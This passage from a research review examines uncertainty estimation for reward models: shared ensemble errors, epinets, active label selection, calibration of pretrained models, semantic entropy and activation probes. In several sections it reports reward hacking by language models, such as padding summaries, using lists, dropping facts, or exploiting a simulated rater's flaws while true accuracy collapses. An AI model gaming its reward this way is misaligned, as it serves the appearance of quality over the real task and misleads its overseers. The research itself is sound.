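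The pre-trained model that a reward model starts from has a lasting effect on how it scores answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They scored every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models ranked words about freedom and achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training and then stayed about constant. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it, and reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their seeds, so the study does not show how much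 difference the seed alone would make.

### Flaws that every member rewarded

Thomas Coste and colleagues had argued earlier in 2023 that ensembles effectively prevent reward hacking, based on experiments with synthetic labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and were less optimistic. They looked at what language models wrote after reinforcement learning against separately pre-trained ensembles and found several flaws that all members had rewarded:

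- About half of the assistant's replies contained lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the human preference data the share was about 8%, among preferred and rejected replies alike.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became very short and left out numbers. A summary that asserts almost nothing is unlikely to contradict the article.

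Agreement of this kind is weak evidence of correctness when the outputs are far from the training data. For example, five reward models might be trained on summaries of 20 to 40 words, in which people slightly preferred the longer ones. The models might estimate that ten extra words add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points to a summary's score. All five estimates are reasonable within that range. But nothing in the data shows that the benefit stops at some length, so all five models would also give a higher score to a summary of 200 words.

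Penalising disagreement doesn't help in this example. The members' scores spread out as the summary gets longer, but their mean rises faster. Ten more words still add about 0.086 points to the mean minus the standard deviation, and the lowest of the five scores also keeps rising. A language model trained on any of these rules would learn to write longer summaries.

Afrin and Shihab give the general relationship. Suppose each member's error on an output is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, all independent of one another. If disagreement is the variance of the members' scores, then for J members:

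variance of the ensemble's error = shared variance + individual variance / J

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

Shared variance increases the ensemble's error but not the expected disagreement among its members. In a five-member ensemble where the shared variance and each member's individual variance are both 1, the error variance is 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the shared variance rises to 9, the error variance rises to 9.2 and the expected disagreement stays at 0.8.

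Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without outside information or further assumptions, no analysis of the scores can reveal the error that all members share. If every member overrates an answer by two points, their scores are the same as those accurate members would give an answer two points better.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that as an ensemble of reward models grows, optimising its average score approaches the result of optimising the average over all reward models that the same procedure could produce. Any error in that overall average therefore remains, however large the ensemble. When all members are fine-tuned from one pre-trained model, the average includes the peculiarities of that pre-training run. Pre-training each member separately averages those out, but not the errors that come from the web corpus, the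 architecture or the human labels.

Some of the flaws in current reward models seem to come from the labels. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. An older one favoured long answers. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, penalised length and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Changing the data had thus reversed a flaw that persisted across five pre-training seeds. All five models shared another flaw, preferring a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure".

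A small amount of outside information can help prevent accuracy from collapsing when a model is trained on other models' judgments. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school mathematics, with a reward based on how confidently four models from different developers judged its answers correct. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept increasing, much as happened with one evaluator. In a run with a single evaluator, showing it the true answer for just 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse.

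When true answers are unavailable, an uncertainty estimate could at least account for how unusual an output is. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on methods that represent how far an output is from the preference data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to best-of-n selection by subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers unlike those the language model typically writes. Methods that ignore distance may fail in the same way as ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues count dropout among these methods, along with the epistemic neural networks that Osband and colleagues had proposed as an alternative that requires less compute.

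## Uncertainty modules added to one pre-trained model

Osband and colleagues proposed attaching an epinet, a small network that represents epistemic uncertainty, to a single trained model instead of training several models. The best evidence that this works for language models comes from experiments on choosing which examples to label, the task on which Gleave and Irving's ensemble failed.

### How an epinet works

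An epistemic neural network takes a random index z as a second input, next to the ordinary input x. Changes in the output as z varies represent uncertainty that more data could remove. An ordinary ensemble fits this description if z is the number of the member. An epinet produces the variation more cheaply:

1. The base model processes x and gives its usual output, such as a score for each possible answer. It also passes on its last hidden features, which are the numbers in the layer just before that output.
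2. A random number generator draws z, for example ten numbers from a normal distribution. Each draw acts as one member of a virtual ensemble.
3. A small trainable network takes the features and z, and outputs a correction to the scores.
4. A second small network, the prior network, also takes the features and z. Its weights are random, and training never changes them.
5. The final output is the sum of the base model's scores and the outputs of both small networks.

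output = base(x) + epinet(features, z)

epinet(features, z) = trainable(features, z) + prior(features, z)

The training loss is the usual log loss with fresh draws of z. The trainable network's outputs start near zero, so at first almost all disagreement comes from the prior network. For every z, the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the label frequencies. Where labels are plentiful, the trainable network therefore learns to cancel the prior network, and the predictions stop depending on z. The disagreement remains where there are no labels from which to learn this cancellation.

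The rabbit-duck drawing is a simplified example. Suppose z is either +1 or −1, the base model is undecided, and the prior network adds 2z to the log-odds of "rabbit". The predicted probability of "rabbit" is then 88% when z is +1 and 12% when z is −1. If the training data include many similar drawings on which people split evenly, the trainable network learns to add −2z and both predictions become 50%. If everybody called those drawings ducks, both predictions fall towards zero. If the data include no similar drawings, the predictions stay at 88% and 12%.

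The average is 50% for both the evenly split drawing and the unfamiliar one, but the joint predictions differ. For the evenly split drawing, all four pairs get 25%, while for the unfamiliar one, rabbit-rabbit and duck-duck get about 40% each and the mixed pairs about 10% each.

Osband and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with normally distributed noise, the epinet's predictions approach the exact Bayesian answer as z gets more dimensions. The proof also requires adding random noise to the training labels in a way that depends on z. There is no such guarantee for deep networks.

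An epinet adds little computation because the base model runs only once per input, whereas an ensemble of complete models has to run every member. Each further draw of z reruns only the two small networks. With BERT as the base model, the trainable one has roughly 40,000 weights, while BERT has more than 100 million, so a hundred draws take far less computation than a second run of BERT.

In the first large test, Osband and colleagues froze a trained image classifier, added an epinet, and compared the result with an ensemble of 100 separately trained classifiers. The classifier with the epinet gave much better joint predictions, with fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members combined. Adding the epinet barely changed the accuracy of single predictions.

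### Half the labels for BERT

In the 2022 study that Irving co-authored, Osband and colleagues added an epinet to BERT and fine-tuned the model on the classification tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. The largest task, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At each training step, they drew 40 examples at random and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied with z. They then trained on the four examples whose probabilities varied most, so only those four needed labels.

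The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on random subsets of the data. It was strong because the team picked the best learning rate, batch size and stopping point for each subset in hindsight. On average across the tasks, the epinet matched the baseline's full-dataset performance with half the labels. On MNLI, it also reached a higher final accuracy.

The gain came from selecting which examples to use. With random examples, the epinet did much worse, and on many tasks it never caught up with the baseline. When it had the same tuning and random subsets as the baseline, the two were indistinguishable on MNLI.

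Ensembles and dropout also saved a substantial number of labels, contrary to what Gleave and Irving had found. The two studies differed in several ways:

| | Gleave and Irving | Osband and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict which summary people prefer | Classify sentences and sentence pairs |
| Label noise | High, with about 73% agreement between labellers | Low on MNLI, according to the paper |
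| Prior networks | None | In the epinet only |
| Selection | 1 of 16 candidates | 4 of 40 candidates |
| Labels used | At most 4,096 | Enough to match training on the full dataset |

Some of these differences probably don't explain the conflicting results. Prior networks can't be essential, because ordinary ensembles and dropout worked without them. Gleave and Irving's selection rule was stricter, keeping one candidate in 16 rather than one in ten. Both studies started from a single pre-trained model, so the BERT result is direct evidence that active learning can work with a shared base.

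Label noise is a more plausible cause. On MNLI, the epinet also beat the baseline when it chose examples by total uncertainty, though by less than when it chose them by epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues explain that the two kinds of uncertainty are highly correlated on MNLI because its labels are not noisy. A method can therefore do well on MNLI without separating them cleanly, but this is much less likely when the labels are noisy preferences between summaries.

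The number of labels may matter too. Gleave and Irving stopped at 4,096 labels, when the reward models still had little data for estimating their own uncertainty. Tuning may also matter. Of the five dropout rates that Osband and colleagues tried on MNLI, only one matched the baseline in all three runs, so a reasonable method can fail with the wrong settings.

Neither study changed these factors one at a time. Osband and colleagues also didn't repeat the oracle test, so their result doesn't show how well disagreement tracked the size of BERT's errors.

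### Choosing between newly written answers

Later work at Google DeepMind tested uncertainty modules on noisy preferences. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) put ten small networks, called heads, on the frozen features of Gemini Nano, a small Google model. A penalty kept each head near its own random starting weights.

The preferences came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. Two simulated judgments of the same pair of responses agreed only about 62% of the time on average, as one would expect if 75% of people preferred one response and 25% the other. The labels were therefore about as noisy as real preferences.

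For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, of which the rater compared two. The team tried four ways of picking them:

- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model without uncertainty estimates and favours responses with high predicted rewards.
- Infomax takes the pair for which the heads' predicted preferences vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two heads at random and takes the favourite response of each.

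Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth of the 30,000 comparisons that passive exploration took to reach the same quality. It also did much better than Boltzmann exploration, the best method tested that didn't use uncertainty estimates. Boltzmann exploration also learns from earlier feedback which responses are promising, so the additional gain must come from the ensemble of heads.

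For example, on one prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration both wrongly favoured the second at some points during training. But the heads' uncertainty range still included the possibility that the first was better, and double Thompson sampling eventually corrected its mistake, while Boltzmann exploration did not.

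Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it fell behind because it selects responses for comparison that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor. Gleave and Irving used a similar variance rule, but this problem probably doesn't explain their result, because they measured accuracy on all kinds of comparisons rather than the quality of the best response.

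Thompson sampling had a fairer test in the Gemini experiment than in 2022, because each head ranked responses to the same prompt. It could also choose among 4,950 pairs of responses for each prompt instead of from a fixed pool.

### A tenfold saving with several causes

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used the same idea while training the language model itself. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated human feedback with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their own reward model had one ordinary head and an ensemble of 100 small ones, each the sum of a trainable network and a fixed prior network. These heads increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

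For each prompt, Gemma wrote 16 responses, and the procedure picked the pair for which the 100 predicted preferences varied most. When the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the predictions varied most for "positive" and "Neutral." They varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment," and a rater's choice between those two would teach the model almost nothing.

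With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched conventional training on 200,000. But the tenfold saving is not due to uncertainty estimates alone, as the four training methods in the study show:

- Offline training collects all comparisons on responses from the starting model, then trains the reward model, then the language model.
- Periodic training does this repeatedly, collecting another 25,600 comparisons each time on responses from the latest language model.
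- Online training updates both models after every 64 comparisons. The rater compares two responses chosen at random from the 16.
- Information-directed exploration is online training in which the ensemble's disagreement determines the pair.

Only information-directed exploration uses uncertainty, but periodic and online training also did much better than offline training. A good part of the saving therefore comes from collecting feedback on the model's current responses. Online training needed a small positive constant added to each training signal, because performance eventually collapsed without it.

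The step from online training to information-directed exploration measures the value of uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues describe the gains from online learning and from uncertainty as enormous, but they give no separate figure for either. The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the chosen pairs help train the language model as well as the reward model. Pairs of very different responses might be better for training the language model regardless of what they reveal about uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues also did no online run with a selection rule that ignores uncertainty, like the Boltzmann exploration in the 2024 study.

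The paper's most striking figure is a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the win rates against the starting model:

win rate after n comparisons = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between methods, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison each. The thousandfold figure assumes that the offline curve holds up to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as in the experiments. The figure is also very sensitive to b. A saving that grows from tenfold at 20,000 comparisons to a thousandfold at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold.

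Both Google DeepMind studies are limited by their use of simulated feedback. The same simulator supplied the preferences and judged the final responses, so a language model that learned to exploit its flaws would have appeared to improve. Human preferences may also be harder to predict from a language model's features than another language model's preferences are. Still, the two studies are good evidence that uncertainty estimates from a single base model can reduce the number of labels needed, even when the labels are noisy.

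### Comparisons between modules

Since each of these studies used its own setup, it is hard to tell from them which kind of module is best. *RewardUQ* compares four methods on the same preference data:

- an ensemble of small heads on frozen features
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable adjustments to the layers of a frozen model
- dropout just before the last layer of a fine-tuned model
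- a single linear head with a formula for its uncertainty

Its main score rises when a model is confidently right and falls when it is confidently wrong. A model counts as confident if its ranges for the two rewards don't overlap.

The linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three training datasets. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that use frozen features did much better on models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. On general-purpose Qwen3 models, adapters and dropout did better than the frozen-feature methods because their training could also change the features.

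Better features therefore came from more fine-tuning, without any change to pre-training. This does little for developers who want to collect fewer labels, unless someone else has already trained a suitable reward model. *RewardUQ* also didn't test whether a higher score leads to better label choices or less reward hacking.

Other researchers have put the uncertainty inside the model, in a low-rank adapter. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) inserts a few random scaling factors between B and A and trains the mean and variance of each factor. This added only 912 parameters to a Qwen model with 7 billion. Unlike with an epinet, ten draws require ten full runs of the model, because each draw of the factors changes weights throughout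 it.

They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on multiple-choice questions. On a small dataset of ambiguous sentences, their method reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's error from 20.1 to 8.9 percentage points, while an ensemble of three ordinary adapters reduced it only to 19.1. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the new method's error was 10.9 points, close to the ensemble's 11.2, and the ordinary adapter's was 12.9. On several other datasets, the ensemble had the lowest error.

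Calibration also got worse on unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning on school science, the 7-billion-parameter model with the new method had a calibration error of 2.4 points on similar questions and 16.9 on university chemistry, where an ordinary adapter had an error of 23.3.

*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) presents a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Li and Wicker trained a small network to predict a probability distribution over the router's scores and averaged over draws from it. In a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM, this cut the calibration error from 25.2 to 1.5 points, with almost no loss of accuracy and about 1% more computation. Dropout in the router reduced the error to 3.7 points, so much of the improvement doesn't require their method.

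Their uncertainty signal was also better at recognising medical questions as unfamiliar. It ranked a random medical question above a random familiar one 84% of the time, compared with 68% for a standard signal from the unmodified router. It was no better than the standard signal on easy science questions, at 61%, but these were more like the training data.

These results are useful mainly for systems that abstain when unsure. Good calibration is not enough for choosing labels, and neither study tested whether its method helps with that.

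### Errors in the shared features

All of the heads and the BERT epinet receive the text only through the base model's features. If two texts have the same features, the module has to give them the same predictions and the same uncertainty. This is easiest to see for the linear head in *RewardUQ*. If f is the list of features, w the head's weights and fᵀ the list f written as a row, then

reward = wᵀf

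uncertainty = √(fᵀ H⁻¹ f)

The matrix H summarises how the features differed between the two responses in each training comparison. The formula uses only these features of the text, and it gives low uncertainty to combinations of them that varied a lot in training and high uncertainty to those that varied little.

Suppose an article says a meeting is on Tuesday, and two summaries are identical except that one says Tuesday and the other says Thursday. If the features don't record whether the day matches the article, both summaries get the same reward and the same uncertainty. Adding more heads on these features would not help, because none of them could distinguish the summaries.

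The module can still be good at choosing which labels to collect. A label is useful for training a head only if it can improve the head's predictions, and disagreement among heads is an estimate of how much improvement is still possible. If the features don't contain the relevant information, no label can teach the head to use it. Asking people about the two summaries would therefore be a waste, and the procedure correctly avoids doing so because the heads disagree little about them.

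The same low disagreement is harmful when the goal is to prevent reward hacking. A language model that learns to write summaries with wrong dates would get high rewards with little uncertainty, so a penalty on uncertain rewards wouldn't stop it. Separately pre-trained models might disagree about such summaries, because their features can differ, as they did in Yang and Park's experiments.

Training the base model along with the module reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the BERT and Gemma experiments, labels could also improve the features, but all heads still used the same features at any moment, so their disagreement didn't include uncertainty about those features. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work. In their online method, the rater keeps judging the language model's latest responses, so new labels can correct an error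 that all heads share, even if their disagreement never revealed it. A language model trained against a fixed reward model doesn't have this protection.

An epinet could also get information directly from the input, bypassing the features. In the image experiment, part of the prior network consisted of small random networks that processed the image directly, so two images with the same features could still get different uncertainty estimates. The BERT epinet had no such part. A random network that processes the text directly might help flag unusual inputs, but it would contain no information about which differences between texts matter.

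It is unclear how many errors a module misses in practice. The image experiment compared an epinet with separately trained networks, but none of these language experiments compared a module with separately pre-trained language models.

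## What an ordinary pre-trained model already knows about its own errors

Gleave and Irving tried to estimate uncertainty from disagreement between fine-tuned copies of a model. A single pre-trained model might also signal uncertainty through the probabilities it gives its answers, how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, or its internal activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output). If these signals track errors well, ordinary pre-training already supports uncertainty estimation, and the remaining problem is how to extract the estimates.

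### Why next-token training favours calibration

Log loss, the usual pre-training loss, is lowest when a model outputs the true probabilities. No real model does this, but calibration requires much less. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is right only 60% of the time when it gives its top answer a probability of 70%. Lowering that answer's probability whenever it is 70% would reduce the loss. Such a simple correction should be easy to learn, so a well-trained model should already have made it. They prove that a model's confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss.

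Image classifiers also train on log loss, yet some are badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when training stops. Developers of language models stop before the loss on unseen text rises, while developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training even as the loss on unseen images gets worse.

A model that is well calibrated on tokens may not be well calibrated on whole answers. A model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of the first token depends largely on phrasing, and the probability of any exact sentence is low even if the model always names Paris. Most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict too, so a model could be well calibrated across all tokens while being overconfident about the one that names the city.

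### Grouping answers by meaning

The usual way around this is to ask the same question many times and group the replies by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies to each question and, for most kinds of question, had a second language model reduce each reply to a short answer. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. The model is calibrated on meanings if this confidence matches how often the largest group's answer is right.

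Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how spread out a model's replies are over groups that share a meaning. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded replies, eight meaning Paris and two meaning Rome. The entropy of the exact wordings is 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten replies. The entropy of the meanings is only 0.72 bits, and it would be zero if all ten meant Paris.

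To be calibrated on meanings, a model must also be able to predict from the question alone how its own replies will be distributed, though not which one is correct. This is because making every reply that means "Paris" less likely requires adjusting probabilities from the first token, before the model has named any city. Nakkiran and colleagues have only partly proved this part of the theory, so most of the support comes from experiments.

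The experiments included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, difficult factual questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Base models, which have had only pre-training, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest. A further test on school mathematics used small adapters trained to predict a base model's distribution of answers from the question. Models whose distributions the adapters predicted well were also better calibrated, as the theory predicts.

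This is strong evidence that ordinary pre-training leaves a usable signal, though it may not be the one Gleave and Irving needed. Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty about meaning, so it can be high for reasons other than ignorance. If someone asks for a favourite colour, for example, a model's replies should fall into many groups. A measure of total uncertainty suits a system that abstains better than one that chooses examples for people to label.

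### How later training distorts the probabilities

Many of the instruction-tuned models in the same study were miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence. Comparing three versions of Mistral 7B helps locate the cause. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained on log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), was much worse calibrated. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It doesn't reward the model for outputting true probabilities, so there is no theoretical reason to expect it to preserve calibration.

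Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, also made models miscalibrated in mathematics. Calibration on meanings requires a model to predict its answer in advance, which it usually can't do when the answer depends on a long calculation. Base models became underconfident. On school math problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 replies. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately.

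*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows that the pre-trained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was clearly worse after post-training. The same post-training improved the model's scores on measures of factuality.

A simple correction can often undo the distortion. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested an Anthropic model trained with human feedback, which at first looked very badly calibrated. Dividing its output scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities made the probabilities less extreme and largely fixed the problem on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause errors that one constant can't correct. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning aimed at calibration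 reduced the error that DPO had left.

However, correcting a model's calibration does not prove that its confidence still carries much information about which answers are right. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tests the confidence that GPT-5-nano stated in words when labelling edited news headlines for humour. A correction fitted to labelled examples reduced the calibration error from 27 percentage points to less than one. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was still 0.233 after the correction, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The corrected confidence was therefore about right on average but can't have separated correct labels from incorrect ones very well.

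### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to get more direct confidence estimates from base models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one method, the model answers a question and is then asked whether its answer is true. The probability it assigns to "true" is the confidence estimate. Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model several of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on short-answer tasks.

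A model's calibration can depend heavily on how a question is worded. The models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and larger models were better calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

A second method predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. The team sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and fine-tuned the model, with an extra output, to predict the share that were right. The table shows how well this prediction separated questions the model usually got right from the rest. It reports AUROC, the chance that a random question the model usually got right gets a higher score than a random question from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

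| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all the tasks except school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictor trained on trivia did better than chance on every task, but on most other tasks it did much worse than one trained on them. Its probabilities transferred less well than its rankings. On the last-word task, for example, it gave nearly every item a low probability.

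The model's estimates responded sensibly to new information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 18%. Adding an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

Such a predictor may simply have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different pre-training data. On trivia questions that only the first model got right, its average prediction was 46%, against 41% for the second. On questions that only the second got right, the first averaged 41% and the second 48%. The predictions therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much. General difficulty is still useful for deciding when to abstain, but it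 does little to identify the mistakes peculiar to one model.

### Separating ignorance from open-ended text

Questions with one right answer also make the task easier because nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. Ordinary text mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and so do the human preferences that Gleave and Irving used. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two can be told apart using a pre-trained model's activations.

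They contrast "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one correct continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so the team used a larger model as a stand-in. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended, and kept tokens on which its prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits.
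2. They ran a larger LLaMA model, with 30 or 65 billion parameters, on the same text. If its entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one, they labelled it as aleatoric.
3. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the small model's activations, to predict the label. The small model's own weights stayed fixed.

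They balanced the two classes and the tokens just before the target, so the probe could not succeed merely by learning, for example, that uncertainty is usually high after a full stop.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 with the 30-billion-parameter model as the reference and 0.93 with the 65-billion-parameter one. The small model's entropy alone reached only 0.54 in both cases. So even when two of an ordinary model's predictions are equally spread out, its activations can show that only one of them comes from missing knowledge.

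Ahdritz and colleagues also tried an ensemble of 14 copies of the small model, fine-tuned with different seeds. It scored only 0.64 and 0.60. This fits Gleave and Irving's observation that copies of one model disagree too little where disagreement would signal uncertainty, but it weakens the inference that pre-training must change, since the base model already contained the information. However, the comparison with the probe was uneven, because the probe learned from labels supplied by the larger model and the copies differed only in their last layer.

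Probes trained only on Wikipedia transferred well to other kinds of text, scoring about 0.8 on computer code and on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. Probes on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model scored lower, at 0.86 on Wikipedia and 0.68 to 0.80 on the other kinds of text.

These figures leave out the difficult cases, where the large model was somewhat uncertain. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy for the LLaMA pair with the 65-billion-parameter reference fell from the high 80s to about 75%. Accuracy could be lower still on ordinary text, where the two classes are far from balanced.

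A larger limitation is that the reference model comes from the same family and was trained on the same kind of data, so the labels only identify gaps in knowledge that a bigger model of that family would not have. Developers also can't label their largest model's uncertainty this way, because they have no larger model to use as the reference.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried a method that needs no labels. The prompt contains the text, one of the model's own guesses for the next token, and then the text again. A model that lacks a fact should be more likely to copy the guess than one that correctly spreads its probability over many possible continuations. The method's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.61 for the 30-billion-parameter one. On Pythia models it did little or no better than chance.

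### Many directions instead of one

If probes work because pre-training gives a model one general representation of uncertainty, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, tested this on 16 sets of questions and tasks covering facts, common sense, science, mathematics and programming. For each set, they recorded which answers a model got right and trained a linear probe to predict this from the model's activations. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the model's activations move along it as errors become more likely.

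Cohen and colleagues found useful directions in base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the probes predicted correctness with 58% to 76% accuracy across the 16 sets, with an average of 69%, which they compare with 50% for guessing. They report the best layer for each set, so the figures are probably slightly too high.

The directions were mostly specific to their dataset. A probe trained on one set often performed close to chance on another, and the directions for different sets were nearly at right angles. The main exception was mathematics, where probes worked across three collections of word problems, though some of the factual sets also shared a usable direction. The probes transferred much less well than those of Ahdritz and colleagues, possibly because predicting whether a whole answer is correct is a different task from recognising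 a token that a larger model would know. Each probe may also have picked up features of its particular questions, so the result does not establish that the models have many separate kinds of uncertainty.

Larger models did not have clearly better probes. Cohen and colleagues report that instruction tuning improved the probes and their transfer between datasets. The average accuracy of the best probes rose from 69% to 73% for Llama 3.1 but stayed at 72% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Instruction tuning often distorts a model's output probabilities, so even unchanged probe accuracy suggests that the internal signal can survive such training.

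### Confident mistakes

If a model puts 95% of its probability on a wrong answer, ten samples will all give that answer about 60% of the time, and the semantic entropy computed from them will be zero. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, but no new evidence about whether that answer is true.

Calibration limits how common confident mistakes are. When a calibrated model gives answers a 95% chance of being right, only 5% of them are wrong, though its confidence can't show which ones. This limit applies to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found their larger models well calibrated on that test, but in a multiple-choice format that listed the right answer among the options.

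Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two examples that show what repeated sampling can and can't reveal. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and sampling easily exposes this kind of guess. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 but never the correct answer, 1. Grouping those replies might show some doubt, but no group would contain the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, got it right by spelling out the word, so a different model could expose an error that repeated sampling did not correct.

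A probe could in principle catch confident mistakes, because it learns from graded examples which activations tend to precede errors. The evidence so far doesn't show how well this works. Ahdritz and colleagues' main tests covered only tokens the small model was already uncertain about. Cohen and colleagues included confident answers but did not score them separately.

### Strong models supply few errors to learn from

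Probes trained on graded answers need examples of wrong answers, and these are getting harder to find. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) points out that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. If a model gets nearly every training question right, a probe can do well by always predicting success, but that probe will be overconfident on harder questions.

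They simulated this future problem by training probes on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, using easy science and common-sense questions that the models got right more than 90% of the time. The proposed remedy is to damage a copy of the model so that it fails on easy questions, train the probe on the copy's activations, and use the probe on the undamaged original. They damaged copies by dropout and by unlearning, which trains the network to do worse on chosen examples. With either method, the copy has to stay similar enough to the original for the probe to transfer.

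On two difficult tests, probes from the dropout copies had better Brier scores than ordinary probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, and probes from the unlearning copies did in 10. The gains came mainly from calibration. For example, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 25% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A probe reading its activations after each answer had a calibration error of 55 percentage points. Dropout reduced this error to 18 points, but the probe's AUROC also fell from 0.69 to 0.62, meaning it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

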